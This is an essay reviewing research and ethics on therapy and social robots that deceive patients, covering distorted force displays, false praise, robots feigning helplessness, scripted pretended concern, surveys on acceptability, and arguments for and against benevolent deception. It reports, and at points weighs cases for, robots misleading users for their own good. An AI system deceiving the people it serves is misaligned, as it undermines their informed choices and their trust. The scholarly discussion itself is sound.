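Error augmentation makes a patient's mistakes look or feel larger than they are. The reasoning resembles the model of Emken and colleagues, in which people correct each movement in proportion to the last error. If a 2-centimetre error looks like 2.6 centimetres, the correction should also be larger. The method relies on how people respond to mistakes and does not require them to believe anything in particular about their own strength.

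*Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* (Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky, 2007) describes the Carnegie Mellon group's test of hidden distortion. Fifty-one able-bodied adults in five groups practised moving into a pinch while a line on the screen showed where each finger should be. Three groups used the index finger and thumb together for 200 trials, and two used only the thumb for 160. After 80 trials with accurate feedback, the software began to enlarge the displayed errors by 20%, first for one finger at a time and finally for both together. It also inflated the error score shown after each trial. A control group of ten saw accurate feedback throughout.

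Nobody noticed the distortion. In the group that had the index finger distorted first, moving the distortion to the thumb made the thumb improve more than in the control group, while the index finger improved less. People seem to have shifted their attention to whichever finger looked worse. By the end, however, the distorted groups performed no better than the control group, and enlarging the errors made no difference to people who used only the thumb. Everyone found the task extremely difficult and said it took a lot of concentration, which may have left little attention for the other finger.

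Clinical results are mixed. *Does visual error augmentation offer advantages during bimanual therapy in individuals poststroke?* (Celian, Puzzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 38 people with long-standing strokes practised reaching with both hands while balancing a virtual ball on a tray. For half of them, the display exaggerated any difference in height between the hands by 30%. After nine sessions over three weeks, Fugl-Meyer scores had risen by an average of 2.2 points, well below the threshold for clinical importance. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.069). Celian and colleagues suggest that people may need to feel the enlarged error as well as see it.

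Their suggestion rests on two earlier randomised trials by the same group, in which a robot also pushed the arm further in the direction of its error. Both found better results with error augmentation. In the first, the system enlarged stroke patients' errors without their knowledge. This trial is probably the best evidence that a false display can be part of an effective treatment. But researchers have a separate reason for concealment, since people who know which treatment they are getting may respond to that knowledge. The trial compared enlarged errors with ordinary ones and did not test whether patients would do as well if they knew about the enlargement, so its result does not suggest that the treatment needs to be secret.

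Some researchers in the field regard deception itself as a tool. The abstract of World Wide's *Deception, ExoNETs, SmushWare & Organic Data*, a talk on error augmentation and related methods, lists "deceiving the patient" among its leading-edge insights.

An experiment by Latash and colleagues, which Matsuoka and colleagues describe, suggests that openness about a distorted display can even help. People pressed with several fingers while a screen showed the total force, but the software halved or doubled some fingers' contributions before adding them up. People who didn't know this kept pressing as before, while those who knew the multipliers changed their pattern at once. The task differs from therapy, since people who knew the multipliers knew exactly what to do, but it suggests that a patient who understands a distorted display can use it deliberately.

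A therapist could introduce Celian and colleagues' game by saying, "The screen exaggerates any tilt to make it easier to see." A patient whose weak hand was 2 centimetres too low would still see a gap of 2.6 centimetres and a ball about to roll off the tray, but would know that the real gap was smaller.

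## Robots that praise falsely or misstate what they can do

A robot that talks or gestures can mislead a patient without distorting a display. It can respond to a wrong answer as if it were right, pretend to need help, or act as though it cares how the session goes. Researchers have tried all three, though mostly with people who were not patients.

### Praise for wrong answers

In *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (2016), Shim and Arkin report the experiment on false praise that comes closest to rehabilitation. They asked 34 older adults, with an average age of 69, to do two tasks at once. They modelled the tasks on exercises for older people and people with Parkinson's disease, but did not specifically recruit people with Parkinson's.

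Participants sorted six kinds of pills into weekly organisers, following instructions on a tablet. Ten times, at random moments, a recording played a string of letters, such as L K H C Q T R, and participants had to name the third letter from the end, in this case Q. They didn't know when the string would stop, so they had to keep the latest three letters in mind while they sorted.

After each answer, a small humanoid robot called Nao made a happy or sad gesture. The gestures were always accurate for half the participants, but for the rest, the robot began making the happy gesture after wrong answers too once the participant had made more than two mistakes. Everyone also did a round in which a screen turned green or red instead. The false signals applied only to the letters, so the robot never made the happy gesture for a wrongly sorted pill.

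The deceived group answered 5.33 questions correctly on average, and the other group 6.6. Shim and Arkin report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.5). But with about 17 people in each group, the spread of scores they give would imply a p-value of about 0.02, meaning the deceived group did significantly worse. One of the published figures is probably wrong, and it isn't clear which. In either case, false praise did not raise the scores.

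The deception did change how people felt. The deceived group gave lower ratings on all six workload scales. Three differences were significant: frustration (p = 0.044), time pressure (p = 0.009) and effort (p = 0.006). The effort question asked how hard participants had worked to reach their level of performance.

### More engaged, or trying less?

Shim and Arkin conclude that deceptive feedback increased participants' engagement with the task and reduced their frustration. They suggest that it also motivated participants to finish quickly.

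Their results fit the opposite reading better. More engaged people should have reported more effort, or at least answered more questions correctly, but the participants did neither. People who believe they are already getting the answers right have less reason to concentrate. Of the three results, only the drop in effort remains significant after a standard correction for testing six ratings at once, which makes chance findings more likely.

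Still, a lower rating doesn't prove that people tried less. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments with false force displays, people's ratings of their own effort followed the screen almost perfectly. Shim and Arkin's participants may have worked just as hard and then concluded from the happy robot that the task was easy. The speed and accuracy of the pill sorting might have helped settle this, but the paper compares the two groups only on the letters.

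The fall in frustration could also have other causes. When the robot was honest, it responded to mistakes by acting disappointed. Deceived participants saw fewer of these sad gestures, and that alone could have made the session more pleasant. If so, a robot that responded to mistakes with a plain "not quite" might have reduced frustration just as much without deceiving anyone.

Money may also have had an effect. Shim and Arkin told participants that, if they sorted the pills in time, they would earn $15 for missing no more than one question, $10 for missing fewer than three and $5 otherwise. (In fact, everyone received the full amount.) The false signals began at about the point where a participant would have dropped to $5. Participants who believed the signals could have thought they would still earn $10, while those in the honest group knew they would not.

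The robot gave deceived participants only 1.93 false signals on average, and none received more than three. Two misplaced gestures seem unlikely to make a whole session feel easier, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect who was in them.

The important difference for therapy is that false praise may reduce effort, whereas under-reporting a patient's force increases it. Praise for a wrong answer suggests to patients that they have done enough. False praise might still be worthwhile for a patient who is about to give up in frustration, because a session with slightly less effort is better than none. But the experiment didn't test whether false praise would make anyone stay longer or come back the next day.

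Participants rated the robot's feedback as more helpful and more trustworthy than the screen's (4.42 against 4.02 out of 5 for trustworthiness), and one described wanting to please the robot. These averages combine honest and deceptive feedback, but they suggest that people may believe a robot's false praise more readily than a green light on a screen.

### Robots that act helpless

A robot can also encourage people to do a task by appearing unable to do it itself. Most research on such robots involves children. The University of Tsukuba's *care receiving robot* page traces the idea to Fumihide Tanaka, who in 2009 proposed a robot for children to look after and teach. *Progressive Development of an Autonomous Robot through Parallel Comparison* (Matsuzoe, Kuzuoka and Tanaka, 2014) describes a version for English lessons that deliberately gives wrong answers. CNN (2018) cited parents' reports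 that some children enjoyed teaching the robot so much that they repeated the games at home without it.

The method relies on an effect that *Social/dialogical roles of social robots in supporting children's learning* dates to the late 1960s, when studies of peer tutoring found that tutors progressed more than the children they taught. Explaining something shows tutors what they haven't understood. With a robot that needs teaching, every child can be the tutor, including the one usually at the bottom of the class.

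*Teaching social robots* (2025) tested whether a robot's mistakes matter when children teach it. Researchers told 114 children aged 8 to 11 that a Nao robot called Beta needed to learn which planets, countries and cities various aliens came from, but a hidden researcher controlled Beta's answers from a script. One group taught a robot that was always right. For another group, Beta got new material wrong but remembered what it had been taught, as a real learner might. For the last group, Beta answered correctly on new material but then failed on material the child had just covered.

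Children used more teaching strategies when the robot made mistakes. They thought the robot with normal mistakes learned better, but they themselves learned most from the one whose mistakes made no sense. The extra teaching did not explain this advantage. Perhaps a pupil that forgets what it has just heard makes the teacher go over the rule again in their own head. Designers who want children to learn by teaching a robot may not need to make its pretence realistic.

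Feigned incapacity has also been used in real therapy. Gargot, Asselborn and colleagues (2021), in *It Is Not the Robot Who Learns, It Is Me*, describe a boy with severe dysgraphia (impaired handwriting), dyslexia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and poor motor coordination. At eight he refused to use any kind of pen and had tried to break his in frustration. After a year of weekly occupational therapy, his writing was still too poor to score on the standard test.

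His therapists then asked him to teach Nao to write. The robot moved its arm over a tablet as if writing, while software displayed a badly written word on the screen. The boy wrote the word properly as an example, and the software made the robot's next attempt look more like his. The therapist could change how quickly the robot "learned". Between lessons, the boy played tablet games that trained the pressure, tilt and speed of his pen.

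Over 20 weekly sessions, the boy stopped avoiding writing, both in therapy and at school, and his handwriting and posture improved greatly. Two experts scored his writing tests without knowing which session each came from, so the improvement is fairly credible. The cause is much less certain, because the study covered only one boy and had no comparison. The games, the therapist's attention or growing older may have helped as much as the robot did.

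It is also unclear how far he was deceived. The robot's arm did not produce the writing, and its clumsiness was a setting. But the software adapted to his examples, so the claim that he was teaching it was partly true. The paper's title is printed as a quotation, which suggests that someone in the sessions, presumably the boy, understood the purpose. If he did, the pretence still worked as a game after he saw through it.

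None of this evidence comes from adults in rehabilitation, and it offers little guidance on a home robot that tells a stroke patient it can't lift a cup. A child loses nothing if Nao's handwriting stays bad, but an adult who can't lift the cup will go without a drink unless the robot stops pretending and helps. A false belief about what a robot can do may also outlast the exercise, and someone who thinks it is too weak to lift a cup may not think to call it after a fall.

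Adults may also resent the discovery more than children do. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reviews 16 experiments on deception in human-robot interaction (HRI). In one, by Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito, a robot moved more slowly than it could and then suddenly sped up. The 20 participants felt outwitted when the robot revealed the speed it had hidden. That robot was not trying to help anyone, though, and a patient might forgive a kinder motive.

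A robot can ask for help without pretending to need it. Berzuk and colleagues cite a robot that people helped for nearly 30% longer when its script drew on their cultural background. They mention it as a warning about how easily robots can pressure people, but the finding also suggests that how a robot asks can matter a good deal. A therapy robot could openly use a well-judged request.

### Pretended concern

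Coaching robots often speak as if they had feelings. A robot that says it is looking forward to a session misstates its inner life rather than its strength. Danaher would class this as superficial-state deception, if he counted it as deception at all.

Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, tested whether such talk makes people exercise more. They recruited 92 adults with no wrist problems and analysed data from 90. Each met Pepper, a humanoid robot, which asked them to do a wrist-turning exercise for tennis elbow and to stop whenever they liked. A hidden operator followed a fixed procedure, so that everyone received the same instructions and encouragement during the exercise. Only the conversation beforehand differed:

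| What the robot did beforehand | Average repetitions |
|---|---|
| Gave neutral facts about itself, transport and the weather | 15.1 |
| Said that physiotherapists had programmed it, and gave facts about tennis elbow | 19.5 |
| Said that it was pleased to meet the participant, and responded to their feelings | 24.9 |
| Claimed to share the participant's preferences about exercise | 25.3 |

People did about two-thirds more exercise with the two friendly scripts than with the neutral one. The true gap may be larger, because the robot ended the session at 30 repetitions. Results for the physiotherapy script did not differ significantly from those for any other script.

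Some of the friendly scripts were more deceptive than others. In the last one, the robot asked questions such as whether it was better to exercise alone or with others, or indoors or outdoors, then claimed to have chosen the same answer as the person, whatever that was. The claim was made up, and two patients could discover this by comparing their conversations. "I'm pleased to meet you", by contrast, is a polite phrase that people also use without meaning it. The two scripts worked about equally well, so the made-up claim gives a designer no added benefit.

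The scripts probably didn't work by making people believe that the robot cared. About half of those who heard them rated the robot's friendliness as not very or not at all genuine. Ratings of its likeability and credibility didn't differ significantly between the scripts, and they didn't predict how much people exercised. Winkle and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been unconscious, or that questionnaires designed for judging people don't suit robots. If people respond to friendly talk even when they know it is scripted, telling them about the script may do little to reduce its effect.

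The same research group later asked whether participants had felt deceived (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021, *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*). Only 3 of the 52 people who had heard the friendly scripts called them deceptive and unacceptable. Most of the others thought the robot was not deceptive, or that it was deceptive but acceptable. Many argued that it was obviously a machine following a program. One compared the robot to therapists, who ask how their patients are whether or not they want to see them.

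Some participants thought it deceptive for the robot to give feedback as if it were watching their exercise closely when it might not be, an objection the researchers hadn't expected. One decided that the robot didn't have their best interests at heart because it was friendly at first but then failed to correct their mistakes. For a patient, this seems a more serious worry than overestimating the robot's affection, which may leave them feeling foolish. A patient who overestimates how closely the robot is watching may spend weeks practising a movement wrongly.

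The 2021 paper also tested a more honest script, in which the robot mentioned that it had been built and programmed. Rather than claiming to sympathise or to be pleased, it referred to other people's difficulties and suggested that the patient's therapist would be impressed. In an online study, 121 people watched videos of an actor exercising with the honest robot, the original friendly robot and one that made no small talk.

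On a five-point scale, likeability ratings averaged 3.31 for the robot without small talk, 3.87 for the honest one and 4.02 for the original. The honest script therefore kept about four-fifths of the original's gain in likeability over the robot without small talk. The two friendly robots did not differ significantly in trustworthiness. When asked which robot was the most motivating, 67 people chose the original and 41 the honest one. Some people preferred the honest robot because it seemed more genuine.

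Winkle and colleagues use these ratings to estimate how well each script would motivate a patient, because likeable and credible people tend to be more persuasive. But in their earlier experiment, such ratings didn't predict how much people exercised. The video study shows that viewers like an honest robot almost as much, but not that they would do as many wrist turns for one. Repeating the exercise session with the honest script would test this and would be easy to do.

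It is also unknown how long pretended concern keeps working. The exercise experiment lasted one session, and a robot's show of delight at seeing someone may have less effect by the tenth. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) followed 14 residents of retirement villages through eight sessions with a Pepper robot over four weeks, though it didn't measure exercise. Most residents met both an emotional and an unemotional version of the robot, while four met only the unemotional one. The display of emotion had no clear effect on how well residents accepted the robot or how attached they became to it. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that older people will grow dependent on a machine's affection, but 14 people are too few to rule it out.

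A robot's expressions of concern can also put pressure on users. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a systematic review, warns that repeated negative feedback, talk of health risks and comparisons with other people may leave users feeling guilty, patronised or demoralised. A robot that claims to be sad when a patient skips an exercise could easily make the patient feel guilty about sadness that the robot does not feel.

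### What people find acceptable

After their experiment, Shim and Arkin asked participants whether a robot may hide or misrepresent information if this can help people. The average answer was 3.24 on a scale where 3 meant undecided. Answers to whether a robot should always be honest averaged 3.0. Participants were slightly more accepting of deception when the question named a setting, such as medicine or education.

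Larger surveys have asked about specific cases. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues surveyed three groups of online workers in the United States in early 2023. One group of 86 people judged deception by a human. The other two groups, of 82 and 78 people, judged the same deception by a robot, and the group of 78 also watched videos of most scenarios. Each respondent answered several questions per scenario, which varied whether the learner was calm or upset and doing well or badly. The table shows the share of answers, not of people, that opposed deception.

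| Scenario | Human | Robot (text) | Robot (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False encouragement for an older adult learning to sort pills | 76% | 86% | 77% |
| A false promise to catch a child who jumps into a pool | 71% | 82% | 67% (text only) |
| Letting an older adult win a board game | 38% | 40% | 48% |
| Letting a child win a board game | 29% | 49% | 49% |

Respondents strongly opposed false encouragement in pill sorting, no matter who gave it. They were much more lenient about the board game, Connect 4, in which the deceiver could play badly on purpose or let the other player cheat. Melo Cruz and colleagues caution that the scenarios differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to risk alone.

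The reasons people gave suggest that risk mattered. Among those who rejected all false encouragement in pill sorting, the most common reason in every survey was that a mistake with medicine could be fatal. Far fewer consistently objected to lying itself. In the robot surveys, among those who rejected all false encouragement, 38% of those who had only read about the case wrote that a robot must always tell the truth, compared with 4% of those who had also seen the video. Flattering someone about a memory game, as Shim and Arkin's robot did, or about notes caught with a weak finger would not carry the risk of a fatal mistake. Respondents might have tolerated those deceptions better, but nobody asked them about such cases.

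Respondents gave little weight to the designers' usual reason for false praise, which is to spare a struggling learner frustration. Hardly anyone mentioned the learner's mood when explaining their answers about pill sorting, although the questions described it. Some respondents thought that letting an older adult win a game was insulting and patronising, and some in the video group pointed out that people won't learn to sort pills if someone lies to them about how they are doing.

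These answers came from online workers, not patients. The workers averaged about 40 years old and were imagining someone else, often a 70-year-old. A stroke survivor might be more willing to accept a deception that helped, or much less willing to be its target. The surveys' significance tests also treat each answer as independent, even though each person gave about seven answers on pill sorting, so the p-values overstate how certain the results are. This probably doesn't matter for the large majority against false encouragement, but it could for the closer results on the board game.

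### When people find out

One of the main objections to the false promise at the pool was that the child would stop trusting the teacher or the robot. The child would discover the deception within a second, but a patient might never discover a robot's false praise, or might discover it weeks later, when a relative reads about the robot online.

Most experiments find that robot deception lowers trust. The review by Esposito and colleagues covers 16 experiments with 2,663 participants, more than half of them in a single study. The tasks and measures differed so much that the reviewers didn't pool the results. Few of the robots deceived people in order to help them, so the findings apply only loosely to therapy.

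The driving experiment by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard provides some of the strongest evidence because it had 341 participants online and 20 in person. A robotic assistant lied about the presence of police during a simulated drive, and participants later learned the truth. Trust fell both online and in person, and no type of apology fully restored it, though an apology may reduce the loss.

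Two smaller studies found similar effects, although each result has another explanation. Luc Wijnen and colleagues had a robot deny its own mistake and blame its human partner. The 14 participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game and rated it less kind and less responsible, though no less intelligent. But being blamed unfairly is unpleasant in itself, and a therapy robot that exaggerated someone's success would not be blaming them. In an experiment by Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi, a robot gave 37 people wrong suggestions during a memory card game. They came to see it as less reliable, which is a reasonable response to bad advice whether or not the advice is deceptive.

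The closest parallel to benevolent deception is a study in which Marynel Vázquez and colleagues had 24 university students play whack-a-mole with a robot as referee. In its deceptive mode, the robot secretly evened out the results by awarding close rounds to whoever had lost most often. Players found it hard to tell which mode was in use. Those who went from the honest mode to the deceptive one became more suspicious and trusted the robot less, while trust rose among those who went the other way. Players were just as willing to play again after the researchers revealed the deception. Those who considered themselves slow found the deceptive mode more motivating.

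This result is somewhat encouraging for designers who want robots to flatter patients a little, but it may not apply to therapy. A student who learns that some wins were unearned has lost nothing important, whereas a patient may have used the robot's praise to decide whether to drive again, return to work or manage their own pills.

People who notice a false signal don't always see it as deception. Students called it cheating when a robot playing rock-paper-scissors changed its hand gesture after seeing the opponent's move, but more often assumed an error when it announced the wrong winner. Patients who catch a robot praising a wrong answer may likewise decide that it is faulty and stop relying on its feedback, without feeling betrayed. The therapist would then have to tell them whether the robot works properly, and neither answer would help much.

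Warning people in advance that a robot may deceive them can also lower their trust in it. Melo Cruz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot lowered trust just by suggesting that it could lie, although participants never saw whether it did. A patient who knows that some of the praise is false has reason to discount all of it, including praise they have earned. If they find out afterwards, they may discount the earlier praise as well, and the therapist may have to go through the session records to show them which successes were real.

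## The case for deceiving patients for their own good and the objections

Suppose that a woman who has had a stroke trains her hand on a finger robot, and always stops when the screen shows 10 newtons. Her therapist thinks she could manage 14, so the software begins to show 10 when she pushes with 14. The case for doing this to her runs as follows:

1. More effort improves recovery.
2. The false display gets more effort out of her.
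3. No honest method does as well.
4. Recovery is her own goal.
5. The harms are small and reversible.
6. Therefore, the deception is permissible.

The conclusion follows from the five premises only if we also assume that a deception meeting all these conditions is morally acceptable. This assumption is unstated, and philosophers disagree about it as much as engineers disagree about the facts.

### Whether extra effort brings extra recovery

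The best evidence linking effort to recovery is the poor record of training in which a motor moves a passive patient. But that evidence is little help in judging what the woman in the example, who already pushes with 10 newtons, would gain by pushing with 14.

The gain from deception could also be small. Robotic arm therapy adds about 2 points to the Fugl-Meyer score on average. If a false display increased this by half, which is a generous guess, the patient would gain one more point, the difference between doing one of the test's 33 movements partly and doing it fully.

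A defender of deception can reply that the average can obscure larger benefits for some patients. Those who hold back out of habit or fear may have much more to gain than one point. This is fair, but it supports deceiving only those patients, and a therapist would need a way to identify them. An opening assessment won't identify them, since all three patients in the Carnegie Mellon therapy test later did better than their opening assessments.

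### Whether the deception keeps working

There is good evidence that people push harder when a display under-reports their force, at least for a session. Research outside rehabilitation also suggests that false information can improve performance. Melo Cruz and colleagues cite a study in which software that overstated its confidence in its advice got better results from human teammates. They also credit Brewer's system with better rehabilitation outcomes, but her small, uncontrolled test can't support that claim.

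False praise has no such record. Shim and Arkin's older adults didn't do better with it, and they reported less effort.

The deception may also stop working when patients notice their progress outside the clinic. If, after a month of training, the woman opens a jar that she couldn't open before but the screen still shows 10 newtons, she may start to doubt the screen. Defenders can point to Brewer's finding that distortion changed people's movements even when the researchers had warned them about it. But if the display works on people who know that it may be wrong, there is less reason to keep the distortion secret.

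### Honest ways to get the same push

Nobody seems to have compared honest and deceptive methods over a course of therapy, so the claim that honesty does worse is a guess.

The simplest alternative is to state the challenge. The therapist could say, "You did 10 last week. I think you can do 12, so I've put the line there." *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021), a paper on robots for people with dementia, cites an experiment in which a robot matched the difficulty of a mental game to each player's performance. The players did better, engaged more and enjoyed the game more. Brewer's three patients were also willing to follow truthful targets that rose gradually.

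A stated target might scare off a patient who is afraid of failing. In that case, the therapist could turn off the force display and tell her it is off. This would remove the familiar number at which she stops without giving her a false belief about her force. The fairest test of whether deception adds anything would be a trial comparing a blank screen with a false reading, because both hide her true force and only the false reading replaces it.

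Robots can also help only if the patient pushes, as FINGER does, and the patient can know the rule. This wouldn't do much to encourage more effort from the woman in the example, who already pushes with five times the force FINGER requires. The therapist could raise the threshold, but then she might get no help on a bad day.

Among the honest methods, sound feedback has the best evidence. In Secoli's study, stroke patients who heard an accurate warning tone recovered nearly all the effort they had lost to distraction. But the tone worked on patients whose attention had wandered, and it may do nothing for someone who is concentrating hard and believes that 10 newtons is her limit.

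Truthful praise for effort could replace false praise for success. If a patient kept trying through a round full of misses, the robot could say, "You kept pushing on every one of those." This would offer her some comfort without suggesting that she hit the notes. The robot would have to measure effort first, though, and patients can fool a crude sensor. Honest praise would also contradict a false display. If the robot told the woman that she had just made her strongest push yet, the display would still show the usual 10.

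A therapist can use all of these methods together, so the false display has to outperform the combination by enough to matter. If honest training gained a patient 3 points and deceptive training 3.5, few people would think the extra half point justified weeks of false readings. Honesty can also be part of what makes a treatment work, as with the contract and diary in constraint-induced therapy.

### Pushing people towards their own goals

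Defenders of the rehabilitation robot's display can say that it only helps the woman towards a recovery she has chosen. A carer described a different kind of case to Kubota's group. Another woman, who had dementia, diabetes and cancer, felt ill and wanted to eat only popsicles, sometimes more than ten a day. Carers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her, which would stop her from getting what she wanted.

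Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism means interfering only when a person's choice is uninformed or not fully voluntary, as when a nurse grabs the arm of a patient about to step onto a wet floor he hasn't seen. Hard paternalism means interfering even when the choice is informed and voluntary, as when a nurse hides the cigarettes of a patient who understands the risks of smoking.

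Slacking is automatic, so a robot that counteracts it doesn't override a patient's choice. The case is less clear if she stops at 10 newtons out of fear. If she stops because her thumb aches and she wants to cook that evening, she is making an ordinary choice, and a therapist who overrode it would be a hard paternalist. The robot can't distinguish these cases, because the force stops at 10 newtons in all of them.

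Deception also fits badly with the reasoning behind soft paternalism. When people choose badly because they lack information, the obvious remedy is to give it to them. The nurse can say, "Careful, it's wet." A woman who wrongly thinks 10 newtons is her limit needs to hear that she has just produced 14, but the display conceals this.

If a patient who wants to recover asks to be pushed, making him work harder is hardly paternalistic. The therapist can set hard targets, nag him or reduce the robot's help. It is less clear whether he has also asked for false numbers. Some people would be amused to learn that their trainer had lied about how much weight they were lifting, but others would be upset enough to change trainers.

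The other patient also wants to recover, but she says, "Tell me the truth, even if I do less." If she understands what she may be giving up, deceiving her is hard paternalism. Her wish to recover doesn't change that, because almost anyone who overrides a patient's decision about treatment could say that the patient wanted to get well. The fourth premise is therefore too weak. It should require both that recovery is the patient's goal and that she is willing to reach it through false readings.

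Most patients will say neither of these things. A therapist could ask them, although agreement given in advance raises its own problems. If nobody has asked, it seems safer to assume that the patient wants the truth. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, draws on research suggesting that people believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. The woman presumably believes what her screen shows in the same way.

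The woman's weak hand is also no reason to doubt her judgement. Kubota and colleagues distinguish the ability to carry out decisions from the ability to express what one wants, and a stroke can damage the former without affecting the latter. Berzuk and colleagues add that a device can reduce people's autonomy without making them feel less free. The woman still decides when to push and when to rest, but she bases those decisions on a number someone else made up.

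Pacific Standard presents this as less of a concern and suggests that users who dislike a therapy robot's lies can easily change the settings, but users can do this only if they know the setting exists.

### What a false number can cost

A robot that understates force by a few newtons may well do no harm during the session, provided that it limits the true force. The greater risk comes afterwards, when patients act on what they believe about their own bodies.

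Overstating a patient's ability is more dangerous than understating it. A patient whose rehabilitation game has exaggerated her every movement may try the stairs without holding the rail, drive before her grip is strong enough for a sharp turn, or persuade the hospital to send her home too soon. The therapist can correct her belief later by showing her the true figures, but by then she may have fallen and broken her hip.

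A patient whose display understates her strength is more likely to be too careful. She may stay in care longer than she needs to, or keep paying someone to cook. She may also reach for everything with her good hand, because she has seen no sign that the weak one is improving. At home, the false display could therefore encourage learned nonuse, the problem Brewer's group developed it to overcome.

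The false display can also hide a patient's fatigue after a session. After training a leg, she might walk to the bus on muscles that have worked 40% harder than she believes.

The therapist may be misled too. If the record shows 10 newtons for six weeks, she could reasonably conclude that the treatment has stopped working, and so could whoever pays for it. A second screen with the true figures would prevent this, but it would involve her in the deception. When the patient asks, "Am I getting any stronger?", a therapist who has seen the true figures must lie, dodge the question or reveal the deception. Any colleague who reads the chart will face the same choice.

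| | Understating achievement | Overstating achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Effort in the session | Likely to rise | May fall |
| Main physical danger | Overexertion while training | Falls and accidents afterwards |
| Likely mistake at home | Avoiding things she can do | Trying things she can't do yet |
| Confidence | She gets no credit for real progress | She feels better, perhaps without reason |
| Learning the truth | Good news about her hand, bad news about the robot | Bad news about both |

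Understating a patient's strength is easier to justify than overstating it on most of these counts. A patient may forgive the deception more easily if she learns that she was stronger than she thought rather than weaker, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Even mild flattery has a drawback, which Sætra illustrates with a couple getting ready for dinner. If one of them always says that the other's outfit looks good, they may both be happy, but the one who asks can no longer rely on the answer. Similarly, a robot that praises everything can't help a patient find out whether she can manage her own pills.

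The harms look small and reversible if the deception is brief. A therapist might show the woman a false reading once, to find out how hard she can push, and then tell her, "You thought that was 10. It was 14." She would be misled for only a few minutes, and learning the truth would correct the false belief that was holding her back. This is probably the strongest case for a false display, and it is much stronger than the case for showing her false figures for six weeks.

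### Whether a good purpose is enough

Even if all five premises were true, patients might have a right not to be deceived. Ronald Arkin raises this possibility in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018). Kant held that lying is wrong whatever it achieves. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could approve of a robot that deceives someone to calm them during a rescue or to help manage a patient with dementia. Arkin doesn't choose between these views. He wants to start a discussion, and points out that researchers had no guidelines for robotic deception.

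The taxonomy he developed with Shim also leaves the question open. Calling a deception "other-oriented" identifies whom it is supposed to benefit, but doesn't show that the person does benefit or would want to benefit in this way.

Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell make a more direct case for deceptive robots in a 2017 book chapter, *White Lies and Silver Tongues*. They told Gizmodo that people normally follow standing norms such as "be truthful" and "be polite", and that deceivers have an ulterior motive that overrides one of them. That motive can be good, as when someone feigns interest in a colleague's favourite team to be friendly. If a murderer asks a robot where his victim is, a robot that can lie could send him the wrong way instead of only keeping quiet. Danaher says that Isaac and Bridewell accept deception whenever it serves a greater good, which for them includes getting along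 smoothly with people.

These examples show that an absolute ban on deception would be too strict, but they do little to justify the false force display. Patients and therapists use force readings to make decisions about recovery, which they don't do with a colleague's interest in football.

In a more useful example from Isaac and Bridewell, which Danaher retells, a friend asks for an opinion of a poem and is told "you must have put a lot of work into it". A robot could say much the same after a bad round, which would be kind and true if the patient had worked hard.

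Bridewell also objects to describing deception as putting false beliefs into people's brains, because people don't have to believe what they hear and can weigh it against its source, context and content. This is reasonable when people can check what they are told, but a patient who has little feeling in her fingers and whose hand is behind a divider has almost nothing to weigh the number against.

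Matthias (2015), in *Robot Lies in Health Care*, takes a position between a general ban and a general licence. From an analysis of trust and autonomy, he derives four conditions under which a robot may deceive a patient, and he thinks that deception is sometimes "morally indicated", not merely permissible. In outline, the deception must:

- be in the patient's best interests
- increase the patient's autonomy
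- not lead to harm
- be transparent

The false display has a mixed result under these conditions. It would be in the woman's interests if it improved her recovery, but nobody has shown that it does. A stronger hand would give her more choices next year, though the false number makes her choices today less informed. The harm depends on how well the designers limit the force and how long they keep up the deception. The Carnegie Mellon version, at least, clearly fails on transparency because it was meant to go unnoticed. Authorised deception, which the patient agrees to in advance, might pass.

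Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the effects of deception and give no credit for good intentions. They accept that some deceptions are harmless fun and that others may improve people's health, as the robotic seal Paro seems to do for some vulnerable users. Their position in this paper is less strict than the one Melo Cruz and colleagues attribute to them, that robots should never deceive. The Sharkeys worry that people will trust robots with decisions the machines can't make, or that robots will replace human company.

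Their main proposal is to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as regulators do with drugs. Sensitive uses, including those involving vulnerable older people, could be prohibited until the manufacturer showed convincing evidence of benefit. A false force display would not meet that standard today, but it could if a good trial showed that it helped patients.

But a test based on effects doesn't fully address the case of the patient who asked for the truth. If the false display helped her and she never found out, it would be hard to say how it harmed her. She still seems to have a legitimate complaint, because the therapist ignored her request.

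The Sharkeys also discuss two more extreme, opposing views. Robert Sparrow thinks that people have a duty to see the world as it is, and that imaginary relationships with robots violate that duty. Sorell and Draper think that robot deception is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates someone for the deceiver's own ends. By their standard, a therapist could use the false display purely for the patient's sake, but it might be wrong for a manufacturer to use it, since the manufacturer could also hope to advertise how hard its patients work.

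### When deception becomes betrayal

Danaher thinks a robot that misstates facts about the outside world should be judged by the same standard as a person who does so. The robot may falsely tell the woman that she pushed with 10 newtons if a therapist may, and not otherwise. He is more concerned about hidden-state deception, such as a robot falsely claiming that it can't lift a cup, because he thinks this can amount to betrayal.

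Danaher takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin relations with thick ones. A sale is a thin relation, with few duties beyond the contract. Friends and family have thick relations, built on shared history and a sense of belonging, and they owe one another loyalty. Betrayal gives someone good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant. Danaher argues that robots can form thick relations with people by sharing their lives, and that companies which market robots as companions or carers should accept the duties that come with the role.

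A finger exoskeleton that someone uses for nine sessions probably doesn't qualify. A home robot might, if it had talked to a man every morning for a year while claiming that it couldn't lift his cup. On learning the truth, he would remember all the times he had struggled when it could have helped. Danaher reserves his strongest criticism for concealment that goes against the user's interests, and this concealment was meant to help. But the man would have to trust the robot's makers about that, after their robot had lied to him for a year.

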